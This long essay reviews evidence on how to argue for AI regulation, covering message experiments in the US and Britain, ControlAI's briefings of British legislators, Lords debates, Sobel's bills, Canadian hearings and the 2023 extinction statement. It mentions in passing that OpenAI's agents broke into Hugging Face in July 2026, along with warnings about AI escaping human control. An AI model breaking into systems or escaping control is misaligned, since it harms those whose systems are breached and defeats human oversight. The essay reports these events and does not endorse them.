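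Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could noticeably lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where one message was written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real. It did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message's theme matters more than its style, and the jobs and children themes support this, since they scored well in every style. But the researchers concede that they tried only a few of the many possible messages, and a better sentence about extinction might have scored higher.

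Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the result suits the foundation's plans. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. But the authors also fear catastrophe from AI. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they seem to have been open to finding that most people respond differently.

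### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran its randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, it had planned to show different groups different harms and measure both what people intended to do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

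*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial that compared arguments on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The 14 is an index score, not a percentage of people. The leading score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers measured the other harms against the leader, and an index of that kind can make small differences look large. If average willingness to act were 5.0 out of 7 for environmental harms and 4.6 for extinction, some ways of building the index would put them very far apart.

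The petition is the more interesting result, because signing is a real political act, even if it takes little effort. But the figure of more than a quarter covers everyone in the trial. Comparing the two strategies would require separate signing rates for people who read about extinction and people who read about the environment. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original proposal, each had about 430 people. Between two groups of that size, chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points in signatures, but would be unlikely to produce a gap of ten.

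The essay also lists three things that turned concern into action in the trial: anger (the only emotion that predicted action), a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for other people. These findings are weaker than the ranking, because the trial randomised the harms but not people's emotions. People who got angry may already have been more likely to sign petitions. Even if anger does drive action, an advocate could also make people angry about extinction by pointing out that the heads of AI companies have signed a warning about it and are still building the technology.

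Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, its director used to run policy and advocacy at Oxfam, and its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund. Staff with that background might unintentionally write a better text about environmental damage than about extinction, and preregistration would not prevent this. But they had no obvious reason to want the extinction text to do badly, since they had promised in their proposal to produce results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

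### How far the two rankings agree

| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Social Change Lab, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not among the themes | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Close to the top | No separate score |
| Relationships | Not among the themes | 38 |
| Existential risk | Last of six | 14 |

Jobs may have come first in the American test partly because the list had no message about water or electricity. A different category might have come first in Social Change Lab's test if children had been given their own. Americans may also worry more than Britons about losing work. The tasks differed too, since picking the best of four messages is not the same as reading about a harm and then deciding whether to sign something.

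Another likely reason the jobs message did worse in Britain is that people rarely connected the threat to politics. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed this in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People who think this way might well pick the message about jobs from a list and then not sign a petition.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar puzzle after surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs was widespread, yet AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They also invited people to sign petitions on Change.org, so their study, like the British one, measured behaviour as well as opinions.

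Advocates therefore have little evidence for choosing between arguments about jobs, children and water, although local campaigns against data centres are consistent with the environment's high score in Britain. The evidence about extinction is firmer, since two organisations using different methods in different countries both ranked it last. Both studies tested extinction as the main subject of a message, which is a fair test for a leaflet or an advertisement, but they didn't test it as a second reason in a speech about something else.

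### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. If so, a warning that everyone will die would catch people's attention and then lose it. There is some doubt about the theory, because 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic results in *Many Labs 4* (2022) and largely failed.

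Their second explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If each AI system helps build a better one, progress could speed up far more than intuition suggests. People who miss this will find a scenario such as *AI 2027* unrealistic. This explanation may be right, but an advocate doesn't need to ask people to picture exponential growth to warn them that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

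The third is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Most parents can imagine a child growing too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues support this with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches about AI and suicide, however, jumped in August 2025 after reports on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

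Nuclear war does not fit these explanations well, because it also threatens everybody with death and has still produced large protest movements. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of their own cities. This is plausible, but if a connection to lived experience was enough to overcome the fear of death, that fear cannot be much of an obstacle on its own.

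They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates in the case of AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the nearest test, a storytelling experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Some read about a single victim, and others about the same risk in statistics.

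Every story raised concern, and the stories about a single victim raised it more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. Participants' sense of control over the risk explained almost none of it. The effect through vividness was small, at 0.04 on the study's measure of concern, but distinguishable from zero (interval 0.03 to 0.06).

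The most compelling story, and the only one that had not come from a news report, was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This is encouraging for direct advocates, because it suggests that a harm can frighten people before it has happened if the story is about a particular victim. But none of the stories was about human extinction, and the researchers measured concern, not action. They take no position on whether it is good to make people more worried.

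*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that Trippenbach and colleagues give a different third explanation, which is that extinction leaves no victim to rescue and no survivor to root for. They do not make that argument, though Ward's experiment gives it some support.

A simpler explanation is that people don't believe an AI catastrophe is likely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider it unlikely, and someone who thinks so has little reason to sign a petition against it. If this explanation is right, events can change people's minds, whereas stronger evidence of danger will not help much if people are turning away from the thought of death. All the AI experiments described here took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Coxon's warning in September, so repeating the British trial now would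 be a good way to test which explanation is right.

### Has fear of losing control fallen?

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that is right, the public has become much less worried while campaigners have been giving more warnings. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe concern as steady at around 60%, citing a British government survey from 2023 and what appears to be the same Seismic survey.

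Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the reported two-year fall in concern must come from a comparison with an older survey. A difference in question wording alone could produce a drop that large. For example, far more people will agree that losing control of AI concerns them than will name it as one of their main worries. Seismic's staff presumably know their own data best, but the claim that concern halved isn't safe to repeat without checking that both surveys asked the same thing.

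Even the steady figure is a problem for direct advocates. If around 60% of people were already concerned about loss of control, and AI still ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, a campaign may need to give people who are already worried something to do rather than raise concern further.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Müller and Spielkamp, among others, think talk of existential threats distracts from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harm or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much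 more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiment is good evidence that mentioning extinction does not make the public care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, because people can worry about several risks at once, but a legislature has limited time for AI bills, and time spent on extinction may leave less for the other problems.

Advocates who fear extinction might worry about the opposite, that talk of everyday harms makes people less interested in the larger danger. An experiment on AI's environmental impact tentatively suggests that it does not. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, that presented AI as either good or bad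 for the environment. The fifth read nothing. The negative text compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries.

People then rated AI's environmental effects on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered this by about 29 points, and the positive text raised it by about 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. It averaged 42 on a similar scale in the group that read nothing, and the negative text raised it by about 5 points. This increase is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase beforehand and so needed to test only for an increase.

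The negative text also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although it discussed only the environment. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar effect when they advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms. But this pessimism falls well short of a fear of extinction, and the experiment cannot show whether it lasted until the next day.

The results are a warning for Ben, too. The positive text raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points, three times as much as the negative text raised support for regulation. Part of the reason may be that the positive text was about energy use in buildings, so it closely matched the question about subsidies. Still, a company can answer a campaign about electricity with true statements about the electricity that AI saves, while it has no equally easy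 reply to a campaign about loss of control.

The text had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist, but participants did not hear from a lobbyist or learn that anyone had an undisclosed motive. Brodeur and colleagues are economists at Canadian universities with a public research grant, so they had no campaign to promote.

Ana's testimony differs from Ben's only in mentioning extinction as well as the aquifer, and none of these experiments tests the effect of that addition. A researcher could test it cheaply by giving Ben's testimony to one group and Ana's to another, then asking both groups to sign the same petition for a cap on data centres. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that Ana's extra sentence would not make people care less about water. It might still make them think she was a crank, and these studies don't show how often that would happen.

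### Climate campaigners tried changing the subject

The same idea has a longer record in climate policy, where advocates have often promoted emissions cuts as a way to create jobs or clean the air. Paul Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries about what else they expected climate action to do for society. The belief that it would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, correlated with willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important. The pattern was similar among people who doubted that climate change was real.

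That last result doesn't establish that telling doubters about the jobs will win their support. The survey shows only which beliefs go together, and people who already like a policy tend to expect good things from it. This matters to anyone hoping to use the result to persuade legislators who think AI extinction is science fiction.

Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) tested that step in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with a total of 1,675 people, some participants read a justification for cutting emissions based on the risks of climate change, and others read one based on technological innovation and green jobs, better health or stronger communities. The alternative justifications did little or nothing to increase support. Because Bernauer and McGrath assigned the arguments at random, their study is better evidence of what an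 advocate gains by switching arguments.

It is risky to apply Bernauer and McGrath's result to AI, for two reasons. By 2016 most people had been hearing about climate change for years and had made up their minds, whereas in 2025 a single short text could move beliefs about AI's environmental effects by 29 points. Bernauer and McGrath also measured support for a policy, while Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab looked at action. Changing a message's subject may do little for support and much more for action. Most people already want AI to be regulated, so there may be little support left to gain.

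### From the public to legislators

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest sign that results from the public may not apply to people with power. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each affected the choice.

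People in all seven countries supported regulation. Overall, they chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators often come from that group, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey any.

A survey respondent also reads only a few sentences, alone, and answers at once, while a legislator can spend an hour with an advocate, ask what a term means, and have an assistant check the answer before the next meeting. Someone who dismisses a one-line warning about extinction might take a full explanation seriously, or might find more holes in it. Advocates of the direct approach base much of their case on such conversations, and a message test cannot show how they turn out.

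Legislators can also find out who an advocate is. The participants in these experiments had no reason to ask why anyone was telling them about jobs or electricity, and they would never meet the speaker again. A senator who learns that an advocate was using water as a pretext can refuse to meet with that advocate the next year and warn colleagues.

Public opinion still reaches legislators through elections and emails, so a theme that works poorly in a petition can handicap a public campaign. But the same theme may work in a private meeting. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* allows for this, recommending other themes for the public while praising ControlAI for talking to British parliamentarians about extinction.

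## Records of meetings with legislators

ControlAI has published a detailed account of what happens when advocates talk privately with legislators about extinction. Its staff began writing to British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and by May 2026 they had collected 125 signatures for a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. This is good evidence that many legislators will listen to the direct argument and put their names to it. But ControlAI did not try an argument about jobs or children on a similar group, so its account is poor evidence that the direct argument works better.

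### How ControlAI got its meetings

García Martínez describes the first phase in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

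At first she looked for politicians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to politicians who hadn't. More of them agreed to a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested.

She estimates that 80–85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for basic tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several politicians told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. A free briefing was therefore useful to them whatever they thought about extinction risk, and an expert on AI and jobs might have been just as welcome.

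García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement by researchers and company heads, because she thinks a stranger from a campaign group lacks the standing to claim without support that AI could kill everyone. She then explains that developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so they understand little of what goes on inside. She points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release.

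Much of this is an ordinary argument for product safety. A politician who thinks extinction very unlikely could accept all of it and support the campaign.

### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI asks politicians to sign a statement of three short paragraphs, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza reproduces in full. In the first paragraph, signatories say that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

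Lawmakers have signed ControlAI's statement, although people told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. The wording is more cautious than a summary of it may suggest. Signatories endorse an accurate report of what experts have said, but they don't say they share the fear. They also don't ask for a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it has already promised.

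The statement is still direct advocacy, since its first sentence mentions extinction. It also pairs an enormous danger with a modest request, which Soares expects listeners to find fishy. But enough politicians signed it to suggest that many don't mind the mismatch or don't notice it.

### The count so far

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. By December, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported it, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The total was 125 on 5 May 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put it at "more than 125" on 30 July, so growth may have slowed over the summer.

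Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That makes about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%.

ControlAI now says that about one in two British lawmakers it briefs go on to support it. lgonza gives the exact rate as 48.5% and explains that it covers only politicians who did not support the campaign when their meeting began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if the rate applied to all of them, it would account for only about 80 signatures, so dozens of politicians must have signed by email or before their briefing started. lgonza attributes between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents. Others may have signed because a colleague had.

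The rise from one in three to one in two has several possible explanations. ControlAI's staff may have become better at giving the briefing, and AI was in the news more. A politician in 2026 could also see 100 colleagues on the list, which made signing safer. The two rates may not have been calculated the same way.

The totals for all countries count meetings and don't measure support. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 American congressional offices in addition to 279 lawmakers, according to its founder Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026). lgonza counts only 18 members of Congress among those briefed in about nine months, so most of the office meetings were with staff. The equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee did all the American work. In Canada, one employee briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026,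 according to ControlAI.

### What legislators objected to

Many of the politicians and staff García Martínez met had never seen AI do anything impressive. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Some politicians suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She answered that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares for the same reason.

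One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project whose risks were unacceptable. Others were defeatist and asked how anyone could manage superintelligence when governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Some people thought a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers.

These conversations all took place before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so the remark about recipes is probably less common now. The legislators also seem to have had practical doubts that an advocate could answer. García Martínez does not describe anyone taking offence at the mention of extinction.

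But like Samin, she distrusts politeness and judges a meeting by what the politician does afterwards, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. By that measure, the direct argument had failed to win over about two-thirds of the people she had briefed by May 2025. Other advocates would learn more from those people's reasons than from the praise of those who signed.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

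On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate with a speech that ControlAI had helped him prepare. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. The text is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from Labour, led a second debate, on an international moratorium, and also thanked ControlAI for its support.

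ControlAI can fairly claim some of the credit for both debates, but Fairfax was already worried about the subject when ControlAI gave him practical help. He told the House that a book called *The Silicon Idol* had given him a lifelong interest in it, and that he had first spoken about it there in his twenties.

Several peers talked about other harms in the first debate. Baroness Foster spoke about unregulated AI toys and about young people who had killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots, then turned to Hinton's warning about machines cleverer than humans. Two peers listed as supporters in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also made arguments different from ControlAI's. Baroness Kidron said little about superintelligence and was more concerned that Britain depends on American companies, giving the example of a £240 million defence contract with Palantir. Viscount Camrose, a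 former AI minister, asked for an agreed definition of human-level AI and better coordination of global standards, but not for a ban.

In the second debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, ten peers spoke before the minister. Five favoured a moratorium or a ban, and five doubted or opposed one. Most of the doubters accepted that the danger was real but disputed the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones spoke of a possible catastrophe for humanity, but expected President Trump to obstruct any talks about a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium could not be enforced, and asked the government to consider compulsory safety tests instead. Lord Markham regarded a 10% risk as "pretty significant", but worried even more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped.

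These legislators wanted to know how inspectors would find a hidden project and what would happen if China refused to join. An advocate who had prepared only to argue that AI could cause extinction would have had little to say in reply. Neither question comes up in the one-line messages used in the survey experiments, but a legislator who takes the danger seriously soon asks both.

Neither minister mentioned extinction in reply. Both said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and both praised the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Lord Leong, who answered the first debate, said that a recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI escaping human control was not about panic or science fiction. Another minister had already written that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer of 3 December 2025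 published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, raised the subject again in February, Leong acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 and again pointed to the institute, according to Parallel Parliament. The debates got ministers to discuss loss of control in public, but the government's policy stayed the same.

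Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails suited to that threat. Investment is compatible with the other aims because most AI is very different from superintelligence. But a minister could easily grant the investment and forget the recognition and guardrails, which relates to Samin's worry that warnings make governments want more AI.

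### An amendment and a bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security threats.

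Sobel himself argued from both extinction risk and national sovereignty. In an article for PoliticsHome, he cited expert warnings of extinction. In Parliament, he said superintelligence would be like a rogue power inside Britain's data centres and told colleagues that "we need to take back control", using a slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. An MP could have supported him out of concern for national sovereignty alone.

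ControlAI has met few of the people who could turn such a bill into law. lgonza found records of about 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group has briefed the Prime Minister's office and given it a draft bill, but most of its meetings are with legislators who hold no government post.

### Hearings in Canada

Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings at the Canadian Parliament. At one of them, a witness recommended that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that poses an extinction risk, according to a House of Commons transcript. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, told a Senate committee that he wanted to highlight risks "up to and including human extinction", according to the Senate of Canada.

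The committees heard about other harms too. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists Miotti alongside the head of the Human Line Project, which supports people psychologically harmed by chatbots. At the ethics committee's next meeting, also on openparliament.ca, members heard Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and then the Privacy Commissioner. So Canadian legislators heard a mix of arguments even when each witness made only one.

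The Commons industry committee, which also heard testimony from ControlAI, held its last meeting on AI on 16 June 2026. According to Giuliani (2026), the topics included defence, autonomous weapons and public trust, and members expected to report in the autumn. A hearing gives legislators information and puts testimony on the record, but a law requires several further steps.

### ControlAI and other British campaigns

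lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

Their headline figure is 94 parliamentarians a year, which is about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But the 94 include peers, who never face voters, and members of the devolved legislatures. The comparison looks different if only MPs count:

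| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

lgonza also claims that ControlAI recruited more parliamentarians per employee than Zero Hour did. ControlAI's figure was about 31 per employee per year. Zero Hour recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two people working on Parliament, so its figure lies somewhere between 22 and 45. The claim is true only if Zero Hour used about one and a half employees or more.

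ControlAI's result is still impressive. Parliament had already passed a climate law when Zero Hour began, and the People's Pledge had insiders, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson. ControlAI had none of these advantages and was asking about something most politicians had never considered. The Big Ask collected signatures on a parliamentary motion, which requires almost nothing of an MP, yet it helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. Such signatures can lead to a law if a large enough campaign follows them.

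So far, few of ControlAI's supporters have done much more than sign. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the briefings. Even if each came from a different signatory, five out of six signatories would not have made one.

None of the eight campaigns argued for AI regulation on other grounds, so the comparison gives some evidence about ControlAI's skill and the value of face-to-face meetings, but none about whether mentioning extinction helped.

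### Washington before 2026

The elected official at Soares's dinner feared extinction more than the terrorism that other guests had raised, which suggests that not every politician needs a gentle introduction. Any guests who shared his fear had chosen a weaker argument than he would have welcomed. But Soares does not name the official, and one dinner cannot show how common such officials are. Advocates could learn more by asking what worries a politician about AI before choosing an argument.

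The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington nonprofit that began work in 2023, lobbied Congress about catastrophic risk. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to obtain permits. Congress did not pass the bill, and the organisation ran out of money and closed in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, its director, complained that donors who feared AI funded a great deal of research and very little advocacy. The closure is better evidence of those donors' priorities than of legislators' views, although a few early successes in Congress would presumably have made fundraising easier.

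In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened a closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" from AI. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in a statement submitted to the forum that smarter-than-human AI could cause human extinction, and he asked for domestic regulation and international coordination. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new rules on technology, argued that such fears were speculative and a poor basis for policy.

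In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on this forum and eight others. They asked committees to examine the risks of human-level AI, but they also endorsed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. Bourgon was one of many people they heard from, so the roadmap is weak evidence about the effect of his argument, but it does show that senators can hear a warning about extinction and then endorse spending more on AI.

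In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified before a House committee on competition with China. People who fear extinction from AI complained that he had softened his message for Congress. They had some reason to expect more, because Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Fairfax's speech in the Lords. At the same hearing Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised the larger danger herself, as a politician had at Soares's dinner. She asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could release an independent superintelligence that every other country would have to face.

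Legislators heard the direct argument again at a House roundtable in April 2026 and at the Senate briefings by Hinton and Sanders that September. Attending such an event commits a legislator to even less than signing a statement does.

Surveys of officials avoid one problem with these stories, since researchers choose whom to ask. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, reports on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight. Among Republicans, support rose to a majority between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released. Support can rise this way without visits from lobbyists, which is a reason for caution when a campaign takes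 credit for changing minds during an eventful year. The surveys covered local officials, not members of Congress, and the answers are now dated.

### Officials whom the warnings put off

Some officials have openly objected to this kind of talk. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. He was responding to an essay in which Clark had written frankly about his fear of the technology. Within a few months, Clark was criticized both for saying too little and for saying too much.

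Vance and Sacks both opposed most AI regulation, and a campaign about jobs would probably not have won them over either. Their cases are better evidence that direct advocacy gives opponents something to attack than that it loses potential supporters.

Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, is closer to the kind of legislator that people who favour arguing on other grounds have in mind. In the first Lords debate she called herself somewhat sceptical and said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. She then spent most of her speech on the danger of relying on AI when power and data cables can fail, citing a recent blackout in Berlin. She did not say that the talk of extinction had offended her, but an advocate who began with the resilience of public services would probably have got further with her than one who began with superintelligence.

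### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would randomly assign legislators to different arguments before inviting them to meetings. Otherwise, those who dislike an argument can decline to meet and go uncounted. Suppose an advocate writes to 400 politicians about extinction, 70 agree to meet, and 24 of those sign. Another writes to 400 about children, meets 120, and gets 36 signatures. The meetings about extinction lead to signatures more often (34% against 30%), but the campaign about children gets 50% more signatures overall. García Martínez reports how many politicians she met but not how many she wrote to, so her figures can't rule out this pattern.

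Legislators who are told about existential risk and those who hear other arguments for regulation would need to receive the same request, such as compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models. Equally skilled advocates would have to spend the same amount of time on each meeting. The researchers would then count signatures, as well as speeches, amendments and votes over the following year, and divide the totals by the number of legislators invited.

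The hardest part of the experiment is finding someone to make the case about children. An advocate who fears extinction would have to withhold that fear from politicians. A children's charity could make the case sincerely, but then the two groups would differ in the messenger as well as the argument. A trial of direct against mixed advocacy avoids both problems, because the same person can do both kinds of advocacy and disclose the fear of extinction each time.

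A trial would also need to be large. With 200 politicians in each group, it would usually detect a difference between signing rates of 10% and 20%, but it would often miss a difference between 10% and 15%. Britain has only 650 MPs, and ControlAI has already approached many of them. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, most of whom have probably never had a private briefing on superintelligence. They also vote on AI bills every year, so researchers could check how many of those who signed later voted for a bill.

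## Expert warnings and who is believed

Few legislators can work out for themselves whether a superintelligence would escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe. Direct advocates, such as ControlAI's staff, therefore quote people who know more about AI than they do. Advocates who argue about water, jobs or hacking discuss subjects more familiar to legislators, but legislators can easily find specialists who know those subjects better than the advocates do.

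### Two ways to open a meeting

García Martínez compares two openings for a briefing. In the first, the advocate says that AI poses an extinction risk. The politician asks how, and the advocate has to defend an extraordinary claim. In the second, the advocate says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called this risk a global priority in 2023, and shows the politician the list of names. Politicians scan the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

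The second opening shifts the burden of proof because it begins with a claim about the past that anyone can check. A politician who thinks the danger is imaginary has to explain why so many people who build AI signed a warning about it. García Martínez tells politicians that she too was uncomfortable when she saw who had signed, and that she asked herself why they were concerned.

The list of names shows only that these people were worried, and a politician who signs ControlAI's statement will eventually meet a constituent who asks why. García Martínez therefore wants politicians to be able to explain the problem in their own words. The list gets them to take the subject seriously for a few minutes, but after that she needs arguments.

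### What the experts signed

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The introduction explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier.

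Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the statement. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the time, also lists executives from Microsoft and Google and notes that Meta was absent. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

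The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so someone could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. An advocate who tells a senator that hundreds of experts expect AI to kill everyone is therefore misreporting what they signed.

Even a longer text reveals little about what its signatories think. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter demanding that companies pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports a survey of the letter's earliest signatories, who had a wide range of reasons for signing and did not all agree with every line.

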